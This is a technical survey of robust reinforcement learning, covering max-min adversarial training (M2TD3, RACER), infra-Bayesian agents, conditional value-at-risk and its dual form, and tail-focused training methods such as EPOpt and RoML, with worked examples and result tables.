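Alternating training can fail even in an easy game. Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, a 2022 conference paper, give an example in which one player picks $x$ to maximise

$$y^2 - x^2 + \alpha x y$$

and the other picks $y$ to minimise it (α is just a constant here). The only equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player could improve on alone, is $x = y = 0$. The best reply to $y$ is $x = \alpha y/2$, and the best reply to $x$ is $y = -\alpha x/2$. Each round of best replies therefore multiplies $x$ by $-\alpha^2/4$. If α = 3 and $x$ starts at 1, it goes to −2.25, then to about 5.06, and keeps growing. If both players instead take small steps along their gradients at the same time, they spiral in towards zero. For α = 3 this works with any step size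 below 4/13. Stopping each phase of RARL early also helps, though Tanabe and colleagues don't think that it solves the problem.

Gradient steps can also fail by settling on a point that isn't an equilibrium. Suppose that a floor ω ranges from −1 (slippery) to 1 (grippy), that a gait $g$ can adapt from −0.8 to 0.8, and that the return is $4-(g-\omega)^2$, so each gait does best on the floor that matches it. The gait with the best worst case is $g=0$, which earns at least 3 on every floor. If the players start at $g=0$ and ω = 0.5 and alternate small gradient steps, the policy adapts towards the current floor while the adversary moves the floor away from the current gait. Both soon reach their limits, at $g=0.8$ and ω = 1. Training ends with a return of 3.96, which looks good, but the policy earns only 0.76 on the slipperiest floor. The adversary could do far more damage by jumping to ω = −1,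 but its gradient shows only the effect of small changes.

Larger moves wouldn't make the process converge either. If the adversary always jumped to the worst floor, it would alternate between −1 and 1 and the gait would follow, because no single gait and single floor form an equilibrium in this game.

### M2TD3: following the slope of a value function

M2TD3, the method Tanabe and colleagues propose, deals with this by keeping several candidates for the worst environment. If one candidate floor is at −1 and another is at 1, a policy that always trains against the worse of the two will end up near $g=0$.

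In M2TD3 the adversary picks physical parameters ω, such as mass and friction, which stay fixed for the whole episode. The critic, a neural network that estimates returns, takes ω as an input along with the state and the action. After each step, the algorithm adjusts the critic so that its estimate moves towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'), \omega),$$

the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state under the same ω. Because the network is differentiable, the algorithm can compute how the estimated return would change if the robot were slightly heavier. The policy's weights then take a step up the slope of the estimate, and at the same time the candidate with the lowest estimate takes a step down it. The other candidates stay put. If two candidates get too close together, or one is hardly ever the worst, the algorithm replaces it with a random one. Training episodes use random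 parameters at first, so that the critic learns about the whole set, and later concentrate around the candidates.

The extra candidates seem to help. When the mass of a balanced pole was uncertain, going from one candidate to five raised the average worst-case score from 577 to 822, although both figures have standard errors above 100. Fixing ω within an episode also seems to help, since a rival method that assumes the worst ω at every step did worse in most tests than a version of M2TD3 with the same underlying learner. Plain domain randomization got a better worst-case score on a few tasks, and Tanabe and colleagues attributed this to the instability of max-min training. M2TD3 also depends heavily on its critic. If the critic overestimates the return in part of the set, the updates don't push the candidates there.

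### RACER: an adversary that holds back

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, return to adversaries that push. They argue that an adversary bent on doing damage keeps knocking the robot over, so the robot spends its training on the ground and learns little about walking. Their method, RACER, changes the adversary's reward to

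$$r_{\text{adversary}} = -\bigl(r_{\text{robot}} + R(s)\bigr),$$

where $R(s)$ is zero in safe states and grows as the robot gets into trouble, for example as Walker's torso sinks below a height of 1.2. The adversary now loses reward when the robot is close to falling, so it eases off.

RACER's other change is a penalty proportional to the squared difference between its two critics' estimates. The underlying algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), trains two critics and uses the lower estimate because a single critic tends to overestimate. RACER adds the penalty because the two can disagree widely under attack, which makes the lower estimate too low.

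To test the result, Wu and colleagues froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it. These are the mean scores over five training runs, with standard deviations, for RACER, RARL and QARL (the earlier method that RACER extends, which makes the adversary more rational as training goes on):

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | **300 ± 47** |
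| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | **190 ± 191** |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | **310 ± 27** |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | **498.5 ± 0.3** |

RACER has the highest mean on all four tasks, but with five runs each, the evidence is fairly weak. On Hopper the standard deviation is as large as the mean, and on Cartpole the three methods are practically level. The tests of the critic penalty also look noisy. Compared with no penalty, a strength of 0.01 improves the mean on all four tasks, 0.001 worsens it on all four, and 0.0001 improves it again. (Those tests use what the paper calls a robustness metric, which averages the return over a range of masses, frictions and other properties, so it isn't a worst-case score.)

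The adversary in RACER no longer searches for the lowest return, so training no longer directly optimizes the worst case. This may be a good trade if training against the lowest return rarely finds the best worst case anyway. But it could also give the robot less practice at recovering from near-falls, which might be where its worst case lies.

### Learning while the worst case is open

In all of these methods, the designer fixes the environment set in advance. An agent could instead narrow the set as it acts and take the worst case only over the environments that remain. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* implements such agents for very small problems. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can do this for some of its uncertainty, then take the worst case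 over a set of hypotheses without probabilities for the rest.

Updating such a set after an observation can lose the plan's guarantee, as Grand-Clément's two states with a shared $p$ show. Before the run, the best plan is to gamble half the time in state 2. But if the agent reaches state 2 and works out the worst case afresh, it finds $p=0$, refuses the gamble and loses the guarantee of ¼. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by crediting each hypothesis with the expected reward from the cases that the observation has ruled out. State 1 had a probability of one half and a reward of 1 under $p=0$, so that hypothesis keeps a credit of ½, while $p=1$ gets none. If the agent now gambles with probability $q$, the two hypotheses are worth $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{q}{2}$ and $\tfrac{q}{2}$. The lower of these is highest at $q=\tfrac12$, which is what the agent had planned.

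The experiments use bandits, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of two arms that pay 1 or 0. As a check, an infra-Bayesian agent was given a single hypothesis set with ordinary probabilities, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four bandits. In another bandit, the chance of a reward changes at every step in an unknown way, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and its average loss compared with the better arm is at most 0.3 per step. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours arm 1 can lose 0.5 per step. This comparison depends on an unhelpful prior, since according to the paper a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

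A third test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing $1. The agent correctly leaves the $1 whenever the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent knows all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has no unknown environment to be pessimistic about. The problem tests how it handles an environment that reacts to its policy.

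The most informative experiment is the "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the 70% arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is which, but not to whether the world is risky. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets than a policy that knows which world it is in. The Bayesian agents in this table are greedy, meaning they always take the arm with the highest estimated average reward.

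| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent that is badly wrong about the danger. Making that Bayesian agent explore more, through Thompson sampling, hardly helps (64.5% of runs still end in catastrophe). If the Bayesian agent has the right probability, the infra-Bayesian agent ties with it in the risky worlds and does clearly worse in the safe ones. The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median of 39.6 means it picked the poorer arm about 99 times. Catastrophes in 1.5% of runs add about 15 to the Bayesian agent's average regret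 per run, which is still much less than 39.6.

The regrets also imply that the trap goes off about once in 100 pulls. At that rate, a greedy Bayesian agent that knows which arm is which will avoid the trap as long as it gives risky worlds a probability above 4%. The failure in the third row therefore requires overconfidence that the world is safe, and a Bayesian agent with a fifty-fifty prior would also have avoided the trap. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a probability for risky worlds, but someone still has to include the trap among its hypotheses.

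These agents handle only a few hypotheses and a few outcomes, and their regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. They face the same decision repeatedly, with no states to move between. The researchers leave multi-step problems, the kind described by robust Markov decision processes, to future work.

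## What is conditional value-at-risk, and when does it equal a worst case?

The average score over the worst few per cent of environments ranked policies D, E and F more sensibly than the minimum did. This average, called the conditional value-at-risk, comes from finance, where analysts use it to measure how much a portfolio could lose. It is also a worst case over the ways the assumed probabilities could be wrong.

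### A cutoff and an average

Let $Z$ be a random return and α the tail fraction. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the cutoff that marks off the worst share α of outcomes, and CVaR averages over that share:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : \Pr(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\beta(Z)\, d\beta$$

When an outcome straddles the cutoff, the integral counts only the part that falls within the worst α. Policy C earns 20, 60, 80, 80 and 80 in five equally likely environments. For α = 0.3, its VaR is 60. The worst 30% is all of the first environment and half of the second, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 60) / 0.3, or about 33.3. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that CVaR is not always the average of the outcomes beyond the VaR, although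 many people believe it is. Here that average is 20 if the 60 is excluded and 40 if it is included, and neither equals the CVaR.

Conventions differ between papers. Finance papers usually measure losses, so a low CVaR is good. Many also use α for the share of outcomes outside the tail, so their CVaR at 0.95 averages the worst 5%, which is α = 0.05 here. The phrase "confidence level" is ambiguous too. Sarykalin and colleagues use it for the share outside the tail, while *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses it for the tail fraction itself. Readers can tell which convention a paper uses by checking which value of α gives the mean. Here it is α = 1.

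Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give a formula that doesn't require finding the cutoff first. They minimise over losses; for returns, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{c}\left\{ c - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c - Z,\, 0)\big]\right\}.$$

Raising $c$ by a small amount adds that amount to the expression, but it also increases the shortfall in every outcome below $c$, which subtracts the same amount times $1/\alpha$ times the total probability of those outcomes. The expression stops increasing when that probability reaches α, which happens at the VaR. For C with α = 0.3, the expression is 20 at $c = 20$, 33.3 at $c = 60$ and 26.7 at $c = 80$. An optimiser can therefore adjust the policy and $c$ together, and with sampled outcomes a portfolio problem becomes a linear program. The 1999 paper assumes a continuous distribution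 of losses. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) covers discrete outcomes, including finite lists of scenarios such as the five environments.

### Coherence

A common argument for CVaR over VaR is that CVaR is coherent. Rigter lists the four conditions that a coherent measure of risk has to meet, stated here for costs:

- **Monotonicity:** if one option costs no more than another in every outcome, it is no riskier.
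- **Translation invariance:** taking a fixed amount off every cost takes the same amount off the risk.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two options together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR violates the last condition. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of a crash, which causes a loss of 100. At α = 0.05, each robot's VaR is 0, because its chance of crashing is below 5%. But the chance that at least one of them crashes is 7.8%, so the VaR for the pair is 100. The CVaR is 80 for each robot and about 103 for the pair, well below the sum of 160.

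VaR also doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the cutoff are. If the loss from a crash were 10,000, each robot's VaR would still be 0. Sarykalin and colleagues think this can be an advantage when data on extreme outcomes are poor, because a CVaR based on a badly modelled tail may perform worse on new data.

Another popular score, the mean return minus a multiple of the variance, violates monotonicity. A policy that earns 10 or 30 with equal probability never does worse than one that always earns 10, but its mean minus its variance is −80, while the other policy's is 10.

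The mean and the maximum loss are also coherent, so coherence alone doesn't justify choosing CVaR or any particular value of α. CVaR's coherence depends on splitting outcomes at the cutoff correctly. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Expected Shortfall is another name for CVaR), Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out that some definitions of the tail average are not coherent when the distribution has jumps.

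### An adversary who changes the odds

Now suppose that an adversary may multiply the probability $p_i$ of each outcome $z_i$ by a factor $\xi_i$ of at most $1/\alpha$, as long as the new probabilities add up to 1. The lowest expected return the adversary can cause is exactly the CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi}\; \sum_i p_i\, \xi_i\, z_i \qquad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \sum_i p_i\, \xi_i = 1$$

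The adversary does the most damage by raising the probability of the worst outcome as far as the limit allows, then the next worst, until it has no probability left to assign. This multiplies the probabilities of the worst outcomes, which originally totaled α, by $1/\alpha$ and reduces all the others to zero. If only part of an outcome fits within α, that outcome gets whatever probability remains. The new expectation is therefore the average over the worst share α of the original distribution. Writing CVaR as the expectation under this adversary is called its dual form.

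For policy C and α = 0.4, the adversary can multiply each probability of 0.2 by up to 2.5. It gives probability 0.5 to each of the two worst environments, so the expected return is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40, as in the table. At α = 0.2, it can put all the weight on the worst environment, which gives 20. For a finite list of environments, CVaR equals the minimum whenever α is at most the probability of the worst environment.

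The dual form also shows that CVaR guarantees an average score, as the minimum does, but only for some mixes of deployments. C will average at least 40 in any mix where no environment makes up more than half of deployments. A developer who can't say how common slippery floors are may still be confident that they are at most two and a half times as common as assumed. Using such a limit to choose α is more concrete than asking how risk-averse one feels.

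Subadditivity also follows, because an adversary who must choose one set of odds for two robots can't do more damage than two adversaries who each choose the worst odds for one robot. The dual form takes the lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions, so CVaR has the same form as the rule derived from the axioms.

### One budget for the whole run

Chow and colleagues apply this idea to an agent's run through a Markov decision process. At each step, an adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors $\delta_t$, and the results must still be valid probabilities. Along any possible run, the product of the factors may not exceed a budget η:

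$$\delta_1(x_1 \mid x_0)\,\delta_2(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots\delta_T(x_T \mid x_{T-1}) \le \eta$$

They state in Proposition 1 that the highest expected cost such an adversary can cause is the CVaR of the total cost at α = 1/η. A run's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the budget limits how much more likely the adversary can make any run, as the dual form does.

Suppose two steps fail independently, each with probability 0.1, and a loss of 1 occurs only if both fail. The table shows what different adversaries can do.

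| Adversary | First step fails | Second step fails | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total budget of 10, spent on the first step | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total budget of 10, split evenly | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Factor of 10 at every step | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a total budget of 10, the worst expected cost is 0.1 however the adversary divides the budget. This equals the CVaR at α = 0.1, because the worst 10% of runs include the 1% that cost 1. An adversary with a fresh factor of 10 at each step can make failure certain, which raises the expected cost to 1. The gap widens with the number of steps. If ten steps all had to fail, the total budget would raise the expected cost from one in ten billion to one in a billion, while the fresh factors would still raise it to 1.

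The fresh factors form a rectangular set. Chow and colleagues credit Osogami with showing that robustness to such a set corresponds to applying a risk measure again at every step. Researchers call this dynamic risk, whereas CVaR of the total return is static risk.

### What the adversary has to remember

The adversary needs no memory in the two-step example, because nothing it does matters once the first step has succeeded, but in general it does need some. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, with a loss of 1 for each head, and the state after the first toss doesn't show how the coin fell. At α = 3/4, the tail consists of the three results with at least one head, and the CVaR is 4/3.

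The adversary reaches that figure with a budget of 4/3 by raising the chance of a first head to 2/3. After a head it leaves the second coin alone, and after a tail it makes the second coin land heads. Each of the three costly results then has probability 1/3 instead of 1/4. An adversary that can't remember the first toss has to treat the second coin the same way after a head or a tail, so it can cause an expected cost of at most 7/6.

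Chow and colleagues write each factor as depending only on the current state and the next one, which would rule out the better strategy here. But their proof lets the adversary re-weight whole runs in any way, so the equivalence holds in general only if the adversary can use the history or if the state records enough of it.

If a policy looks only at the current state, it is enough for the adversary to keep track of its remaining budget. In *ACREL*, Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) update the budget after each step by dividing it by the factor the adversary applied to the probability of the outcome that occurred. In the coin example, this leaves 1 after a head and 2 after a tail, and the adversary uses that number to choose its next move. They train a policy against an adversary that sees the remaining budget, and prove that the policy has the best CVaR at α = 1/η if both learners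 are flexible enough and reach equilibrium, which training may not achieve. The budget therefore has a definite meaning, unlike the maximum force in RARL.

The agent may also need a memory. Suppose a fair coin first gives it 0 or 100, and it then chooses between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 0 or 30 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, the worst half of runs are those that start with 0. The agent should gamble in those runs, because gambling raises their average from 10 to 15. But if it recalculates CVaR at α = 0.5 after getting 0, the gamble has a CVaR of 0, so it will take the sure 10.

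The fresh calculation gives the adversary a second budget of 2, although it already used the first on the coin. The correct update multiplies α by the adversary's factor at each step (Godbout and Durand, 2025, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*). Here α rises from 0.5 to 1, so the agent should maximise its mean from then on. Chow and colleagues built a dynamic programme on this update, but Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the programme can miss the best policy.

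If the coin gives 100 instead, the choice doesn't affect the CVaR, because those runs are outside the tail. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) breaks such ties by choosing the policy with the highest mean among those with the best CVaR, which here means gambling.

### Errors that the budget doesn't cover

CVaR gives no weight to outcomes with probability zero, because multiplying zero by $1/\alpha$ still gives zero. If a simulator never lets a joint jam, CVaR offers no protection against jammed joints, however small α is. If the simulator and policy are both deterministic and the start is fixed, every run is the same. The CVaR then equals the mean for every α, even if a slightly heavier body would make the robot fall. A robust Markov decision process can include such possibilities if someone thinks to put them in the environment set.

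Small errors that persist, such as errors in a robot's mass or friction, can also exceed the budget. Suppose that each of 100 steps fails independently with probability 0.1, and each failure adds a loss of 1. The mean loss is 10, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 15.5. If the true failure probability is 0.2, the mean loss is 20, well above the supposed worst case of 15.5. The chance of failure at each step only doubles, but a particular run with 20 failures becomes about 85 times as likely, and the budget allows a factor of at most 10.

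Policies trained for CVaR may still cope with errors outside the budget. Chow and colleagues simulated a vehicle crossing a grid with 80 obstacles, where 5% of moves went astray. They trained one policy for mean cost and another for CVaR at α = 0.11. They then ran each policy 20 times on each of 20 altered maps, in which every obstacle had a 50% chance of being shifted to a neighbouring cell in a random direction. The policy trained for the mean failed in over 120 of its 400 runs. The CVaR policy failed in 5, but its successful runs had about 4% higher cost.

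Proposition 1 doesn't explain this result, because a collision in a cell that used to be free had probability zero on the original map. A likelier explanation is that the second policy kept its distance from obstacles to allow for stray moves, and the extra distance happened to help when the obstacles moved, which it might not do in another task.

In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) use the dual form with a learned model that generates whole runs, and they steer those runs towards low returns. They say that some of the runs come from unexplored parts of the task. Such runs could help with situations missing from the training data, but the exact equivalence with CVaR covers only runs that the model already allows.

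### Bad runs and bad environments

The same policy can have a different CVaR over runs than over environments. For example, with a heavy body on a slippery floor, the earlier version of C gets 0 in four runs out of five and 100 in the fifth. We assume that its returns don't vary within any other environment. At α = 0.2, its CVaR over environments is 20, its average return in the worst one. Its CVaR over runs is 12, because the worst 20% of runs consists of the runs that get 0, which make up 16%, and another 4% that earn 60 with a heavy body on a normal floor.

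The version of C that shuffles along and always gets 20 in the worst environment scores 20 whether the score is taken over environments or over runs. Choosing one or the other can still reverse a ranking. If the version that falls did so in only 76% of its runs there, it would score 24 over environments and rank above the shuffling version, but it would score 14.4 over runs and rank below it.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* explains the difference in terms of the adversary's budget. When the outcomes are runs, the adversary can use part of its budget to make bad environments more likely and the rest to make bad luck within them more likely. In the example with a return of 12, the budget is 5. The adversary makes the heavy body on the slippery floor four times as likely, raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and uses the remaining factor of 1.25 to raise the chance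 of falling there from 80% to 100%. An adversary that can only re-weight environments cannot change the robot's 20% chance of not falling there. For the same α, CVaR over runs is therefore never higher than CVaR over environments.

The automated taxi service in the paper's example should be judged by the score over runs. A journey can become extremely long when heavy traffic coincides with a series of red lights, and the passenger is late whichever caused the delay. A company deciding which cities its taxis can serve would learn more from the score over environments, since each city's average already includes the red lights.

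## Can agents be trained on the worst fraction of environments?

A developer can try to improve an agent's CVaR directly by training it on the environments where it does worst. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) did roughly this with simulated robots.

### EPOpt, step by step

EPOpt needs a source distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of physical parameters such as mass and friction. Each round of training then has five steps:

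1. Draw N sets of parameters from the source distribution, which gives N environments.
2. Run the current policy once in each environment.
3. Find the return that separates the worst share ε of the runs from the rest (ε is the tail fraction α under another name).
4. Keep the runs at or below that return and throw the others away.
5. Update the policy on the runs that remain, using any standard method that learns from batches of runs.

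In the experiments N is 240, so at ε = 0.1 each update uses 24 runs. The updates use TRPO, which limits how much the policy can change at each step. Training lasts 200 rounds in the main experiments. When the target ε is below 1, training keeps ε at 1 for an initial period before lowering it (100 rounds in the comparison of different ε values).

One robot is a hopper, a flat figure with four body parts and three joints that has to hop forward. The other is a half-cheetah, which has two legs and has to run. Each parameter follows a normal distribution restricted to a range. The table gives the mean, the standard deviation in brackets, and the range. (Armature is a joint's added inertia.)

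| Parameter | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 6.0 (1.5), 3.0 to 9.0 | 6.0 (1.5), 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Ground friction | 2.0 (0.25), 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 (0.1), 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Joint damping | 2.5 (1.0), 1.0 to 4.0 | 1.5 (0.5), 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Armature | 1.0 (0.25), 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.125 (0.04), 0.05 to 0.2 |

Rajeswaran and colleagues then tested hopper policies on a grid of parameter values. The first row shows results for a policy trained with TRPO in a single environment with the mean parameters.

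| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One environment | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| ε = 1 | **3,224** | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | **3,461** |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | **3,259** | 3,362 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | **2,848** | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | **1,662** | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

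Simply varying the environment (ε = 1) nearly doubles the mean and more than triples the 10th percentile. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 doubles the 10th percentile and reduces the mean by 5%. Lowering it further to 0.05 hardly changes the 5th percentile and reduces everything else, perhaps because each update then uses only 12 runs. The figures have no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

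A return above 2,500 roughly means the hopper finishes the run without falling. The ε = 1 policy falls short of that in more than a quarter of the results, and the ε = 0.1 policy in between 5% and 10%. Tail training has made failures rarer, but the remaining ones are still bad. Rajeswaran and colleagues use the 10th percentile to represent the worst case, and here it is much higher than the 5th.

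In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied friction, damping and armature in training but kept the torso mass at 6, then tested the policies with other masses. The ε = 0.1 policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass had also varied in training. This is encouraging for anyone who can't list every way a simulator might be wrong, but it covers only one parameter on one robot. On the half-cheetah, as on the hopper, the ε = 0.1 policy generalises well across the source distribution.

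The source distribution is itself a guess, and EPOpt can correct it. After each run in the target environment, the algorithm gives more weight to the parameter values that best explain what happened, then retrains in simulation. Starting from a guess about mass and friction that was far off, it had a hopper that stayed upright after 5 runs in the target environment and a good policy after 11. TRPO would need more than 20,000 runs there to do as well from scratch. (The target was also a simulation.)

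### Bad luck gets into the sample

EPOpt's stated objective is the average return over the worst environments, ranked by expected return, but its algorithm trains on the worst individual runs. It runs the policy only once in each environment, so it can't distinguish a bad environment from an unlucky run in a good one.

Suppose half of all floors are slippery, and the robot always earns 50 on them. On normal floors it falls and earns 0 in one run out of ten, and earns 100 in the rest. The slippery floors are the worse environments, with an average of 50 against 90. But at ε = 0.05 the worst runs are exactly the falls on normal floors, so the policy would never train on a slippery floor.

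This probably matters little for the fully trained hopper. Within any one environment, the randomness in its returns comes from the starting position, and the 10th percentile of the ε = 0.1 policy's returns nearly equals their average. It could matter more early in training, when the policy is erratic, or in tasks with more randomness. Averaging several runs per environment before choosing the worst would fix the problem, but it would require several times as many runs.

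Some developers may want to train on the worst runs anyway, as in the taxi service example. They would still need to know that EPOpt does this.

### Why the tail is a poor teacher

The most obvious problem is wasted simulation. At ε = 0.1, EPOpt simulates ten runs for each one it learns from. Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues (2023) report in *Train Hard, Fight Easy* that learning from only the worst fraction α of runs multiplies the variance of the estimated policy update by 1/α. At α = 0.05, the variance is 20 times what it would be with all the runs.

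The runs that survive are also an odd set to learn from. Methods like TRPO are policy gradient methods, which make the actions in good runs more likely and those in bad runs less likely. "Good" means better than some baseline. For the CVaR of the return, the estimated update is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\, R_i \le q} (R_i - q)\, \nabla \log \pi(\text{actions in run } i),$$

where $R_i$ is the return of run $i$ and $q$ is the cutoff. Every run in the sum has a return at or below $q$, so $R_i - q$ is never positive. The update can only make runs less likely. If a beginner's worst runs all end in a fall within a second, it learns to avoid those particular movements and gets no example of hopping. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that small values of ε made learning unstable from the start, which is why they begin with ε = 1.

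Most modern algorithms use a different baseline, the return predicted by a learned critic, because it makes the updates much less noisy. This is harmless in ordinary training but not in tail training. Say the cutoff is 50 and the tail holds two runs, with returns of 0 and 40. With the cutoff as baseline, their weights are −50 and −10. With the tail's own average of 20 as baseline, they are −20 and +20, so the update makes the second run's actions more likely even though nine runs in ten do better. Greenberg and colleagues credit Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015) with showing that any baseline other than the cutoff biases the update, sometimes so badly that it points the wrong way. EPOpt has some of this bias because it fits its baseline to the tail runs alone, but without a baseline, its performance dropped very quickly once ε fell to 0.1.

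### CVaR-ML and RoML: practising on hard tasks

Greenberg and colleagues work on meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Each task is an environment, such as a cheetah with a particular body mass, and the agent has to work out which one it is in from its first experiences there.

Their first method, CVaR-ML, runs the agent one or more times on each task in a batch, averages the returns for each task, and picks the tasks with the lowest averages. It then trains on all the runs from those tasks, including the good ones, so the agent can now learn from a lucky run with a very heavy cheetah.

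They prove that this removes the bias, whatever the baseline. The policy affects how likely each run is, so every update changes which runs make up the worst 5%, and the biased update doesn't account for that. But the policy doesn't affect how often a heavy cheetah turns up. The proof doesn't seem to depend on the agent's ability to adapt, so the same reasoning should apply to EPOpt's stated objective, if the algorithm actually selected environments.

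In practice, CVaR-ML failed completely on the cheetah tasks, even with long training. Greenberg and colleagues suspect the cause was the small number of runs behind each update. Running the agent only once per task (for two episodes) may also have contributed, because it made each task's "average" a single noisy result, and the proof doesn't strictly cover that case. Another possible factor is that the published algorithm has no equivalent of EPOpt's initial period with ε = 1.

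Their second method, RoML, avoids the waste by drawing more hard tasks and training on every task it draws. After each batch, it refits the sampling distribution to the 20% of tasks with the lowest returns, a technique known as the cross-entropy method, and draws the next batch from the new distribution. For example, if rainy days are the hard tasks, the next batch will include more of them.

Without a correction, the sampler could drift towards ever rarer tasks. RoML therefore weights each task by how common it is under the original distribution compared with the current one. It also estimates the return below which the worst fraction α of the original tasks fall. If more than a fifth of the batch falls below that return, RoML refits the sampler to all the tasks below it. The aim is to sample the whole tail rather than focus on the single worst task. When the researchers replaced this sampler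 with a simpler adversarial one, the results got much worse.

The table shows CVaR at α = 0.05 over 1,000 test tasks, with standard deviations over 30 training runs. VariBAD is the ordinary meta-learning algorithm that both methods modify.

| What varies between tasks | VariBAD | CVaR-ML | RoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah: target speed | −202 ± 6 | −897 ± 23 | **−184 ± 4** |
| Half-cheetah: mass | 1,072 ± 16 | 38 ± 6 | **1,259 ± 19** |
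| Half-cheetah: mass, head size, damping | 835 ± 30 | 76 ± 5 | **935 ± 17** |
| Humanoid: mass | 1,283 ± 18 | – | **1,378 ± 20** |
| Ant: mass, head size, damping | 1,365 ± 4 | – | **1,368 ± 4** |

RoML had a higher CVaR than the algorithm it modifies in all 18 comparisons, 12 with VariBAD and 6 with PEARL, another algorithm. Some of the gains are tiny, such as the one on the last row and a PEARL score that rose from 1,140 to 1,141. But the gain was 17% when the cheetah's mass varied. Nobody retuned the settings for RoML. The humanoid trained with RoML learned to handle a heavy body by leaning forward so that gravity pulled it along.

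In a simpler navigation task, an agent can take a short route over an exposed bridge, which rain makes slippery, or a longer, safer route. VariBAD learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell off. At α = 0.01, both CVaR-ML and RoML learned to take the longer route, and RoML learned much faster. So CVaR-ML can work when the task is easy enough.

RoML requires a developer who can choose the training tasks and knows how common each one is. It also requires a family of distributions that can describe the hard tasks. For example, if tasks with very light bodies and tasks with very heavy bodies are both hard, a distribution with a single peak can concentrate on only one of the two groups.

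### Generating bad runs

A learned model can also generate the bad runs. Foffano and colleagues train their agent in a single environment, without specifying a set of environments. Their method, AD-RRL, collects real runs, trains a diffusion model to imitate them, uses the model to generate low-return runs, and trains the policy on those.

A diffusion model produces a run by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. AD-RRL also trains a second network to predict a run's return. At every step, AD-RRL shifts the states in the run in the direction that lowers the predicted return, by an amount that depends on α. Each of the N steps may change the probabilities by a factor of at most $(1/\alpha)^{1/N}$, so all the steps together change them by at most 1/α, the limit CVaR allows. This guarantee relies on approximations, such as replacing a sharp cutoff with a smooth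 function of the return.

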